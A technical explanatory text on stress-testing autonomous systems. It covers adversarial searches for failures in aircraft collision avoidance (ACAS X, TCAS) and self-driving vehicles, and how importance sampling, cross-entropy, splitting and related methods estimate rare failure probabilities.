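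The rewards also do not show which method found the more likely collisions. Koren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from its average in standard deviations. This reward ranks single disturbances correctly by likelihood but can rank sequences incorrectly. In the 16-step example, sixteen disturbances of 1 would total −11.1, while a single disturbance of 16 followed by fifteen zeros would total −2.8. The second sequence would therefore receive the higher reward, although its density is lower by a factor of about 10⁵².

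In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame, so the engineers could learn little about the car. In the second, the car was at fault because it did not monitor the area beyond the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest that the specification count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of blame.

A network that takes the positions of everything in the simulation as input cannot be used when the simulator does not provide them. A network with memory can infer part of this hidden state from earlier observations. Sitorus and colleagues used one in their 2026 tests of a ship's collision-avoidance system, where the adversary set the courses of two other ships. It caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used for training, compared with 58 and 54 for two networks without memory, each trained with a different algorithm.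 During a run, however, this adversary was rewarded for smooth course changes and for heading towards an interception, so it searched for plausible collisions and not strictly for the most likely one.

### Testing the ACAS X prototype

ACAS X monitors nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), derives these instructions, called advisories, from hand-written rules. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that ACAS X instead looks up the penalty for each possible advisory in a table that engineers computed in advance, and chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty.

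The failure in these tests was a near mid-air collision (NMAC), a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier. The miss distance was how far apart the aircraft were at their closest point. Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision at less than one in ten.

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, both carrying the prototype. Each search began from a different situation drawn from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM), a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. The adversary controlled how the pilots accelerated, climbed and turned. The simulated pilots always obeyed advisories, after five seconds for a first advisory and usually three for a later one. From then on, the adversary controlled only their speed and turns. The sensors had no noise.

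Each search consisted of 2,000 runs of up to 50 one-second steps. Of the 100 searches, 18 found an NMAC. This 18% find rate is not the probability of an NMAC in flight. In each of the other 82 situations, either no NMAC was possible or the search missed it, and the results don't show which.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand:

- **Crossing during the pilot's delay.** In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after an advisory to climb but before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advisory, but too late, and the NMAC came 36 seconds into the run. The density of this run was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.
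- **Fast turns and descents.** In another, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. The NMAC came at 48 seconds.
- **Manoeuvres against the advisory.** Some pilots flew the opposite way during the delay before obeying. ACAS X resolved most such cases, and an NMAC usually required a very aggressive manoeuvre.
- **Sudden manoeuvres.** Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one accelerated towards the other, leaving too little time for any advisory to work.

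Most of the failures had several causes at once. The last kind of failure is even rarer than its probability density suggests, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn real pilots about nearby aircraft. The developers could have made ACAS X intervene sooner, but it would then have given more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found an NMAC. The increase from 18% with two aircraft does not show that a third aircraft adds danger, because the three-aircraft searches used half as many runs and their starting situations did not come from radar data. Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all flying towards the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

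ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. With three aircraft, one can receive contradictory messages from the other two, in which case it normally stays level while they fly around it. The most useful finding was that all three can receive contradictory messages in the same encounter. In the cases the search found, they all got the same vertical instruction and continued towards one another without gaining vertical separation. One such run had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, far higher than that of the two-aircraft example above, although densities from such different set-ups are hard to compare. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. In other failures, an aircraft was caught between one above and one below, and it is unclear whether any advisory could have saved it.

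Lee and colleagues also ran tree search and Monte Carlo sampling for equal computing time on the same laptop, again with 100 two-aircraft situations. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit rose, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any limit they tried. The tree search's rollouts are also random draws from the disturbance model, so its advantage came from reusing the beginnings of earlier runs.

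### Searching for differences between two systems

Differential adaptive stress testing helps a developer who is replacing an old system find where the new one does worse. It runs two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds. A search for failures of the new system alone, with each failure then replayed on the old one, would spend much of its time on encounters where both fail.

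The adversary receives the usual final reward for the first simulator, which runs the system under test, and the reverse for the second, which runs the baseline. It is therefore rewarded when the system under test fails and penalized when the baseline fails. If the baseline does not fail, the adversary is rewarded by the baseline's miss distance. It also receives the log-likelihoods from both simulators. The same tree search works unchanged because two simulators driven by one seed behave like a single larger simulator. But once the two systems start to act differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances in each. Because the reward includes the baseline's miss distance, the best-scoring run also may not be the most likely one in which only the system under test fails.

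Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft situations, with 3,000 runs for each, and kept the ten best runs from every search. Among these 27,000 runs, they found 28, from 10 starting situations, in which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not. When they swapped the two systems' roles, they found 39, from 22 starting situations, in which only TCAS had one.

The two sets of failures look different. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly. In one encounter, both aircraft were moving towards each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories to level off, but the aircraft could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the same advisories, which now moved the aircraft back towards each other. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no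 advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In another case, the aircraft turned towards each other from an unusual starting position, and Lee and colleagues could not say whether real aircraft would reach it. The search maximises the likelihood of what happens after the start, so it does not exclude unlikely starting positions.

Several of the TCAS failures involved repeated reversals. In one, two aircraft approached each other almost head-on at the same altitude, and the first advisories arrived just as they crossed in altitude. By the time the pilots responded, following the advisories moved the aircraft back toward each other. TCAS reversed its instructions, the pilots again responded late, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the NMAC. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by alerting slightly earlier and keeping to its first decision. Better tracking may have helped, since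 both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitude reports rounded to 25 feet.

### The Monte Carlo figures

Lee and colleagues also quote results from large Monte Carlo studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in three sets of simulated encounters.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS X |
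|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 |

On the LLCEM encounters, ACAS X had about 20% fewer NMACs than TCAS. For either system, the probability of an NMAC differs about a hundredfold or more between the first and last encounter sets because it depends on which encounters each set contains.

The 18% find rate is not comparable to the 1.744 in 10,000. The find rate is the share of starting situations from which an adversary reached an NMAC, and it was measured on an older prototype, version 0.8.5 of the software. The Monte Carlo studies tested version 0.10.3 and counted NMACs in encounters that no adversary controlled. The differential study used the same versions as the Monte Carlo studies, 0.10.3 of the software and 7.1 of TCAS.

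Even with matching software, the differential counts would cover only encounters in which one system fails and the other does not, while the Monte Carlo figures also include encounters in which both fail. If both systems faced the same encounters, subtracting one failure probability from the other cancels the shared failures, which means TCAS failed alone in 0.435 more encounters per 10,000 than ACAS X did. The differential counts of 39 and 28 cannot be used to calculate this difference, because they depend on how the adversary searched and how many runs the researchers kept.

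The counts are also small. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 39 to 28 about one time in five, but they are not independent, because several came from the same starting situation. The gap between 22 and 10 starting situations is somewhat stronger evidence, since chance would produce one that large about one time in twenty.

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the results of the differential search were broadly consistent with earlier Monte Carlo studies, and wrote that this gave them additional confidence in ACAS X. Their results became part of the certification case. In September 2018, RTCA, the US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

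## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

Counting failures across simulated runs, as in the Monte Carlo studies of ACAS X, gives engineers a failure probability with a margin of error, which a search for failures cannot. Both numbers hold only under the disturbance model used to generate the runs. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) likewise acknowledge that their accident estimates are meaningful only to the extent that testers can model how other people drive.

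### Monte Carlo sampling

The Monte Carlo estimate is the number of failures divided by N, the number of runs. On average it equals the true failure probability, P. To find the typical error, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. One such score has variance P(1 − P), and the average of N independent scores has variance P(1 − P)/N. The relative error is the square root of that variance divided by P:

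relative error = √((1 − P) / (N P)) ≈ 1 / √(N P).

N P is the expected number of failures in the sample. The relative error is therefore 10% for a sample with about 100 failures and 1% for one with 10,000. In the LLCEM encounters, ACAS X had about 1,040 near mid-air collisions, so the relative error was about 3% if every encounter counted equally.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the resulting rule: for a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ, an error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs.

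| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% relative error | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 3.17 in 100,000 (the one-number example) | 3.2 million | 37 days |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3,200 years |

The 10% is a standard deviation, so roughly a third of estimates are off by more than that. A tester needs almost four times as many runs to come within 10% of the true probability 95% of the time.

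Monte Carlo sampling also differs from faster methods in that its accuracy does not depend on the number of disturbances or the shape of the failure region, as Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation*. Engineers therefore often use it to check other methods, according to Zuev (2015) in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its runs from a proposal, q(x), instead of p(x). The estimator comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the definition of the failure probability:

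P_fail = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q. A tester can therefore draw N runs from q and compute

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of w(x) over the failing runs, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The importance weight w(x) corrects for the oversampling. If the proposal makes a particular failure 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

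The estimate is right on average only if the proposal q(x) is above zero for every failing sequence that p(x) can produce. q(x) can be zero for safe sequences, because they add nothing to the sum. If it is zero for some of the failures that p(x) can produce, the estimate is too low on average, and more runs do not correct it.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × ( E_q[ 1{x fails} w(x)² ] − P_fail² ).

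Because the weights enter squared, a few failures with very large weights can dominate the error.

In the one-number example, suppose the tester draws x from a wider normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. About 16% of the runs reach 4 and fail. Their average weight is about 0.0002, and multiplying this by the fraction that fail, 0.159, gives the correct failure probability of about 3.17 in 100,000. By the variance formula, a 10% relative error requires about 3,600 runs, compared with 3.2 million for Monte Carlo sampling.

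Most failures sampled from this proposal still add little to the estimate. Half of them lie beyond 5.6, where the weight is below 0.000002, while a failure at exactly 4 has a weight of 0.0022. A better proposal would give all failures similar weights.

The ideal proposal gives every failing run the same weight. It is the failure distribution, which equals p(x)/P_fail for failing runs and zero for all others. Every run drawn from it fails and has the weight P_fail, so the variance is zero and one run would give the exact answer. But to write this proposal down, the tester would need to know P_fail, which is the number the test is meant to find, and which sequences fail. With a black box, the tester can learn which sequences fail only one simulation at a time.

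Practical methods therefore approximate the failure distribution. They can start from a failure found by a search, but the methods described below can also start from ordinary samples.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of distributions with adjustable parameters for the member closest to the failure distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first samples usually contain no failures, so the method begins with an easier target. It treats the worst tenth of the runs, for example, as failures and fits the proposal to them using their importance weights. It then samples from the new proposal and repeats with a stricter threshold until it reaches the actual failure threshold.

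In the one-number example, let the family be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean. With large samples, the rounds go as follows:

1. The mean starts at 0. The worst tenth of the runs lie above 1.28 and average 1.75, which becomes the new mean.
2. The worst tenth now lie above 3.04. Their weighted average, 3.32, becomes the mean.
3. About a quarter of the runs now reach 4, so the method uses the real threshold. The mean moves to 4.23, the average disturbance among true failures.

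The final proposal needs about 450 runs for a 10% relative error, in addition to the runs used for fitting.

The runs needed to fit the proposal can cancel the gain in precision. O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving car among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They learned the disturbance model partly from recorded highway traffic, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. For a car that relied on lidar, a laser range sensor, 100,000 runs from the fitted proposal gave an estimated probability of a dangerous run of 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of Monte Carlo runs gave 20.0, with a standard error of 14.1. But fitting the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Monte Carlo sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error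 of about 6 per million.

The result was better for a car that steered partly by camera images, because the researchers reused the settings they had found for the lidar car and fitted the proposal with only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. At a different threshold, 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 5.9 dangerous runs per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8. Monte Carlo sampling gave 11.3, with a standard error of 4.6. Adding 20,000 Monte Carlo runs, the number used to fit the proposal, would have reduced that standard error only to about 3.9.

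The choice of proposal family also matters. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, built their family from types of driver, such as one who cuts in fast and close. They report a lower variance than the cross-entropy method and a 33% speed-up. Engineers can also see from the fitted proposal what kind of driving leads to crashes.

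### Splitting into levels

Splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. Corso and colleagues trace it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Reliability engineers know it as subset simulation, the form that Au and Beck (2001) introduced in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*. They tested it on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake.

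The method runs a sample from p(x), keeps the tenth of the runs closest to failure, and sets a threshold that separates them from the rest. It then copies the runs it kept and makes small random changes to the copies, undoing any change that takes a run back across the threshold. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each new sample is a random modification of the last one. Its acceptance rule keeps the new samples distributed according to p(x) beyond the threshold. The method repeats these steps until it reaches real failures, then multiplies the shares of runs that passed each threshold to estimate the probability of failure.

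In the one-number example, the thresholds fall near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and about 32% of the runs beyond 3.72 also reach 4. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs at each of the five levels, the relative error would be about 20% if all runs were independent. It is higher in practice because copies resemble the runs they came from. Monte Carlo sampling with the same total of 5,000 runs would have a relative error of about 250%.

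### Markov chains with bridge estimates

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Each distribution in their sequence is proportional to

p(x) · exp(−β d(x)),

where d(x) is the run's distance from failure and is zero for a failing run. At β = 0 this is the disturbance model, and as β rises it approaches the failure distribution. A Markov chain moves the runs from each distribution to the next, using gradients of the safety score to head towards failures.

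To get a probability, the method estimates the ratio by which the total mass shrinks at each step. Bridge sampling does this by comparing the runs from before and after the step with an intermediate distribution that overlaps both. The error grows as the overlap shrinks, so a neural network reshapes the distributions to make them more alike. The final factor corrects for the runs that still have not failed.

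For each problem, Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows their results converted to typical (root-mean-square) relative errors. For the two racing drivers, these errors include only the variation between trials.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
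|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket 1, landing in wind | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2, landing in wind | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing driver A | 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well for the rockets but did worse than Monte Carlo sampling for the hill-climbing car, whose failure region has a very irregular shape that a Markov chain explores poorly. Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every system, but it needs gradients. The racing simulator did not provide them, so the researchers calculated them from a fitted approximation of it. On a separate toy problem, Monte Carlo sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about one in a thousand, because the overhead of the faster methods outweighed their savings.

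The two racing drivers, both controlled by neural networks, had almost equal average scores of 903 and 899, but driver A had very low scores more than twice as often as driver B. Estimating the probability of a very low score reveals this difference, which finding one bad track for each driver would not have shown.

The estimated failure probability depends heavily on the disturbance model, as the hill-climbing car shows. Other researchers had formally verified the car's neural-network controller for a range of starting positions, but only with zero starting speed. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

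### A proposal that depends on the state

The 2024 study by Delecki and colleagues compares several estimators on systems that run for up to 200 time steps. Fitting one distribution to a whole sequence of disturbances is difficult at that length, so their method, SPAIS, chooses one disturbance at a time. A neural network receives the current state and outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance. Everything else in the run has the same probability under the proposal and under the disturbance model, so it cancels, and the weight of a run is

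w = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂)] × … up to the last step.

The neural-network adversary in adaptive stress testing has the same form, but it learns to earn the highest reward and can settle on one kind of failure. SPAIS trains its network to reproduce the failure distribution, with a measure of error that heavily penalises leaving out failures that p(x) makes likely. It works in a loop:

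1. **Sample** a batch of runs from the current proposal and store their weights.
2. **Compare** each new run with one from a set that the program maintains. The new run replaces the old one with probability min(1, w̃′/w̃), where w̃′ and w̃ are modified weights of the new and old runs.
3. **Retrain** the network on the maintained set, and return to the first step.

The modified weights replace the pass-or-fail indicator with a steep but smooth curve, so that near misses get a small weight. Without this change, nearly all early runs would have a weight of zero and the program would have little to learn from. The final estimate uses the pass-or-fail indicator and all the stored runs, including those from training.

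Delecki and colleagues tested four systems. They took reference values for the failure probabilities from 10 million Monte Carlo runs each.

| System | Failure | Steps × disturbances per step | Failures per 100,000 runs | Failures expected in 50,000 Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | tilts more than 45° | 20 × 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| Crosswalk | car hits pedestrian | 100 × 5 | 5.90 | 3.0 |
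| Aircraft collision avoidance | mid-air collision | 40 × 1 | 2.23 | 1.1 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | hits the ground | 200 × 6 | 6.59 | 3.3 |

Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs per system. The comparison included a cross-entropy method that used the same proposal in every state, and PG-AIS, which learns a proposal by reinforcement learning. Each cell in the next table gives the average relative error and its spread across trials, followed in brackets by the average absolute value of that error. An error of −0.50 means the estimate was half the reference value.

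| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | −0.39 ± 0.99 (0.81) | 0.15 ± 0.36 (0.28) | 0.30 ± 0.55 (0.54) | 0.39 ± 0.88 (0.74) |
| Cross-entropy | −0.54 ± 0.05 (0.53) | −0.22 ± 0.11 (0.22) | −0.18 ± 0.50 (0.26) | 0.63 ± 1.75 (1.13) |
| PG-AIS | −0.41 ± 0.28 (0.47) | −0.26 ± 0.55 (0.41) | −0.91 ± 0.10 (0.91) | −0.91 ± 0.45 (0.94) |
| SPAIS | −0.04 ± 0.06 (0.06) | −0.02 ± 0.13 (0.09) | −0.05 ± 0.27 (0.18) | 0.06 ± 0.10 (0.09) |

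The Monte Carlo errors on the pendulum can be explained by how few failures each trial is expected to contain. At 1.96 failures per 100,000 runs, a trial of 50,000 runs contains 0.98 failures on average. More than a third of such trials contain none and give an estimate of zero. One failure gives an estimate of 2 in 100,000, almost exactly right, and two failures give 4 in 100,000, about twice the true value. The expected spread is 1/√0.98, or 1.01, close to the 0.99 in the table. The average error of −0.39 corresponds to 6 failures across all ten trials, when about 10 were expected, and chance can easily explain that difference.

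The cross-entropy error on the pendulum has a different cause. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the fitted proposal pushed it only one way. If both falls are equally likely, a method that samples only one of them should return half the true probability, which is close to what happened. To produce both falls, a proposal has to push the pendulum further in the direction it already leans. This requires a proposal that depends on the state, such as the one SPAIS learned.

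The cross-entropy estimates also had a spread of only 0.05, the smallest on the pendulum. An engineer without a reference value would have seen ten repetitions agree and wrongly trusted a figure about half the true one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the term "under-coverage" for a proposal distribution that gives too little probability to failures that matter.

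Under-coverage can occur even when the proposal meets the formal condition. A normal distribution always meets it, because its density is above zero everywhere. Suppose the system in the one-number example also failed at −4 and below, and the proposal was a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The proposal would produce a failure on the negative side about once in 800 billion runs, with a weight of at least 15 million. The estimate would be right on average over an unlimited number of runs, but nearly every sample of practical size would miss half the failure probability.

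On the other systems, the cross-entropy proposal gave more weight to intruding aircraft that approached from below, and it was spread too widely at the crosswalk. On the F-16, its errors were larger than those of Monte Carlo sampling. PG-AIS estimated about a tenth of the true probability on both aircraft systems. Importance sampling with a poor proposal can therefore be less accurate than counting failures.

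SPAIS had the smallest average error on all four systems. Its proposals also show how the failures happen. On the F-16, they increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

The reference values also contain errors. Ten million Monte Carlo runs of the pendulum contain about 196 failures, which gives the reference value a relative error of 7%, so the study cannot distinguish SPAIS's average error of −0.04 from zero. All four failure probabilities are near 1 in 100,000 because the study needs reference values. If a failure had a probability of one in a billion, 10 million runs would almost certainly contain none, and there would be no reference value to compare the estimates with.

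### Limiting the weights

A sample's standard error cannot account for failures the sample missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, address this by drawing some of the runs from the disturbance model p(x). If half the runs come from p(x), then the proposal q(x) is at least half of p(x) everywhere, and no weight can exceed 2. They use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence for a finite number of runs, even if the rest of the proposal misses a kind of failure.

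The guarantee makes the result much less precise. The bound adds two margins to the estimate. The first depends on the spread of the weighted results, and the second depends only on the largest possible weight, the confidence level and the number of runs. At 95% confidence with 50,000 runs and a maximum weight of 2, the second margin alone is about 34 in 100,000, or 17 times the pendulum's failure probability. It takes about 860,000 runs to reduce that margin to 2 in 100,000, which is the failure probability itself.

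## Why does finding a failure say little about how often it happens?

A search may return a failure and its probability density after a few hundred runs, whereas estimating a small failure probability can take hundreds of thousands. Engineers usually can't avoid that computation by working out the probability from the failure they found. One failure does not show how large the failure region around it is, a search does not produce runs with the same frequencies as operation would, and a density is not a probability. For some shapes of failure region, the most likely failure does determine the failure probability, or at least how fast it shrinks as the noise decreases.

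### The size of the failure region

Suppose that a run contains two independent standard normal disturbances instead of one, and compare three systems:

- The disc system fails only when the pair of disturbances lands within 0.1 of the point (4.1, 0).
- The line system fails when the first disturbance is 4 or more, whatever the second one is.
- The circle system fails when the pair lies at a distance of 4 or more from (0, 0), in any direction.

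In all three systems, no failure is more likely than the point (4, 0), which has a density of 0.000053. A perfect search could therefore return the same run with the same score for each system. Yet the failure probability is about 1.1 in a million for the disc, 32 in a million for the line and 340 in a million for the circle, so the circle system fails about 300 times as often as the disc system.

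The difference comes from area, because a failure probability is the density added up over the whole failure region. The disc has an area of 0.031 and an average density of 0.000036, which multiply to a probability of 1.1 in a million. The search reports the density at only one point and doesn't measure the area.

The gap becomes much larger with more disturbances. In the next table, the nearest failure is still at distance 4, but the three shapes are extended to more dimensions, so the disc becomes a small ball and the circle becomes a sphere.

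| Number of disturbances | Inside a ball of radius 0.1 | Beyond a flat boundary | Outside a sphere of radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 |
| 20 | 6.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 |

The middle column stays the same because a flat boundary restricts the disturbances in only one direction. In the last column, a system with 20 disturbances fails in most runs, although its most likely failure is still the same distance from the origin.

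Each extra disturbance moves ordinary runs further from the origin. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) gives the distribution of a run's distance from the origin, which peaks at √(n − 1) for n standard normal disturbances. For 20 disturbances, the peak is at 4.36, which is further out than the nearest failure. A run with no noise has the highest probability density, but almost no runs come close to it because so little of the space lies near the origin.

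The same paper considers the worst case, in which every point outside the sphere is a failure. If no failure lies closer than 4 to the origin, the failure probability cannot exceed the figure in the last column. The most likely failure therefore gives an upper bound, provided that the search found the nearest one. The bound is useful with two disturbances, but with 20 it only guarantees that the system works at least 28% of the time. The crosswalk test in the previous section had 500 disturbances per run, and an ordinary run of that length lies about 22 from the origin in standard normal units. A failure at distance 4 would then give an upper bound of practically 1.

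### Runs that a search selects

In the one-number example, suppose an adversary draws x from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. About 84% of its runs fail. If the mean is 3 instead, about 16% fail. The system is the same in both cases, so its failure probability is still 3.17 in 100,000.

Importance sampling could recover that probability from either set of runs by weighting each run to correct for how the adversary chose it. A find rate is calculated without these weights. For many searches, nobody can add them afterwards, because the optimiser chooses each run based on earlier results and there is no known proposal density to divide by. The find rates of 18% and 25% that Lee and colleagues obtained for ACAS X are also unweighted.

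### What the density of a run depends on

Changing the units of a measurement rescales its probability density, and the effect multiplies over the many steps of a long run. Suppose a run has 100 steps with two position errors at each step, which makes 200 numbers. Recording the errors in centimetres instead of metres divides the density of each number by 100, so the density of the whole run falls by a factor of 10⁴⁰⁰ and its natural logarithm falls by 921.

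Unlike probabilities, densities can also exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre.

A run's log-density also depends on its length. The log-density of a draw from the standard normal distribution averages −1.42, so seven steps of ordinary noise add up to about −9.9. A one-step run in which the disturbance is exactly 4 has a log-density of −8.9. The ordinary seven-step run therefore scores lower than the rare one-step failure.

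The extra factors don't affect how a search ranks runs with the same length, units and spread of noise, because they are equal for every run. But they affect the ranking when some runs end early, as happens when a simulated vehicle crashes.

### A commercial truck under three methods

Warner and colleagues ran into all of these difficulties in July 2026, when they tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the program adds an error to that vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. The planner ranks possible paths by a hierarchy of rules, then optimises the chosen path for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides.

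The disturbance model draws the errors from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and 0.225 metres across it.

Warner and colleagues treat the model as a requirement that a sensor has to meet, and its figures do not come from measurements of the truck's sensors. They reason that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This seems right for errors that vary independently from step to step, as the simulated ones do. But a real sensor can err in the same direction for several seconds, and a run of such small errors might be both more common and more dangerous than the model implies. In any case,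 a failure probability computed from this model would describe a sensor that just meets the requirement.

The table compares Monte Carlo sampling with AST and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce a varied set of failing disturbances. It shows the results after training.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
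| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The study lists all three percentages as failure rates, but only the Monte Carlo figure estimates a failure probability. In another Monte Carlo test, the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for how a car follows traffic, collided in 40.1% of its runs, which is also an estimate of a failure probability. Someone who compared that figure with AST's 94.6% would conclude that the commercial planner was more dangerous than the Intelligent Driver Model, even though the planner had no collisions in its Monte Carlo runs.

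The find rate also changed with the settings of the search. Warner and colleagues tried four sizes of the penalty for runs without a collision, with 300 training runs each:

| Penalty | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

The largest penalty produced the most collisions, but they were also the least likely. This trade-off was not consistent across penalties. A penalty of 1,000 produced more collisions than either 500 or 5,000, and those collisions were more likely, though this may be chance because the training runs were so short.

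The learning rate, which controls how quickly the adversary's neural network changes, affected the find rate even more. The find rate was 96% at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 3% at 0.001, although the truck was the same in every test. When the researchers moved the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction and reused the trained adversary, all 200 runs ended in collisions. The weakness is therefore not limited to one scenario, but this result doesn't show how often real sensor errors would follow the adversary's pattern.

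The log-probabilities are really log-densities, which are hard to compare. The averages for AST and diffusion-based sampling differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a density ratio of roughly 10⁵⁹⁹, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more often one kind of collision happens than the other.

Part of the difficulty is that the sum stops at the collision. For a vehicle at the distances given above, an ordinary pair of errors contributes about −2 per step. A collision that comes 100 steps earlier would therefore score about 200 higher, even if its errors were no more typical. Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion-based failures as about as likely as Monte Carlo runs, but the sum for a failure includes only the steps before the crash, while the sum for a Monte Carlo run includes every step of the simulation.

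The noise also causes a distortion because its spread shrinks as the vehicles get closer, which raises its density. An error of one standard deviation along the road is equally probable at 10 metres and 50 metres, but its log-density is about 0.5 higher at 10 metres. AST's reward is therefore slightly higher for runs in which the vehicles are close together, apart from any effect of the collision itself.

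Even so, the gap between the two methods is large enough to suggest that AST did not find the most likely failure. The noise patterns support this, because AST's errors first shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right, when only a shift to the left was needed to cause a collision. The AST collisions also resembled one another and fell into three groups, so the roughly 284 collisions represent far fewer separate discoveries.

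The collisions are still useful for finding out what went wrong. Avoiding four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### What one failure does establish

When the disturbances are discrete, a single failing run gives a lower bound on the failure probability. Suppose a sensor drops each reading with probability 0.01, a run has 50 readings, and a search finds that the system fails when only readings 20, 21 and 22 are missing. That sequence has a probability of 0.01³ × 0.99⁴⁷, or about 6 in 10 million. The failure probability must be at least that high, and each different failing sequence the search finds adds its probability to the bound.

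The bound can be far below the true probability. For example, if any three missing readings in a row cause a failure, the true probability is about 4.8 in 100,000, which is 76 times the bound from the first sequence.

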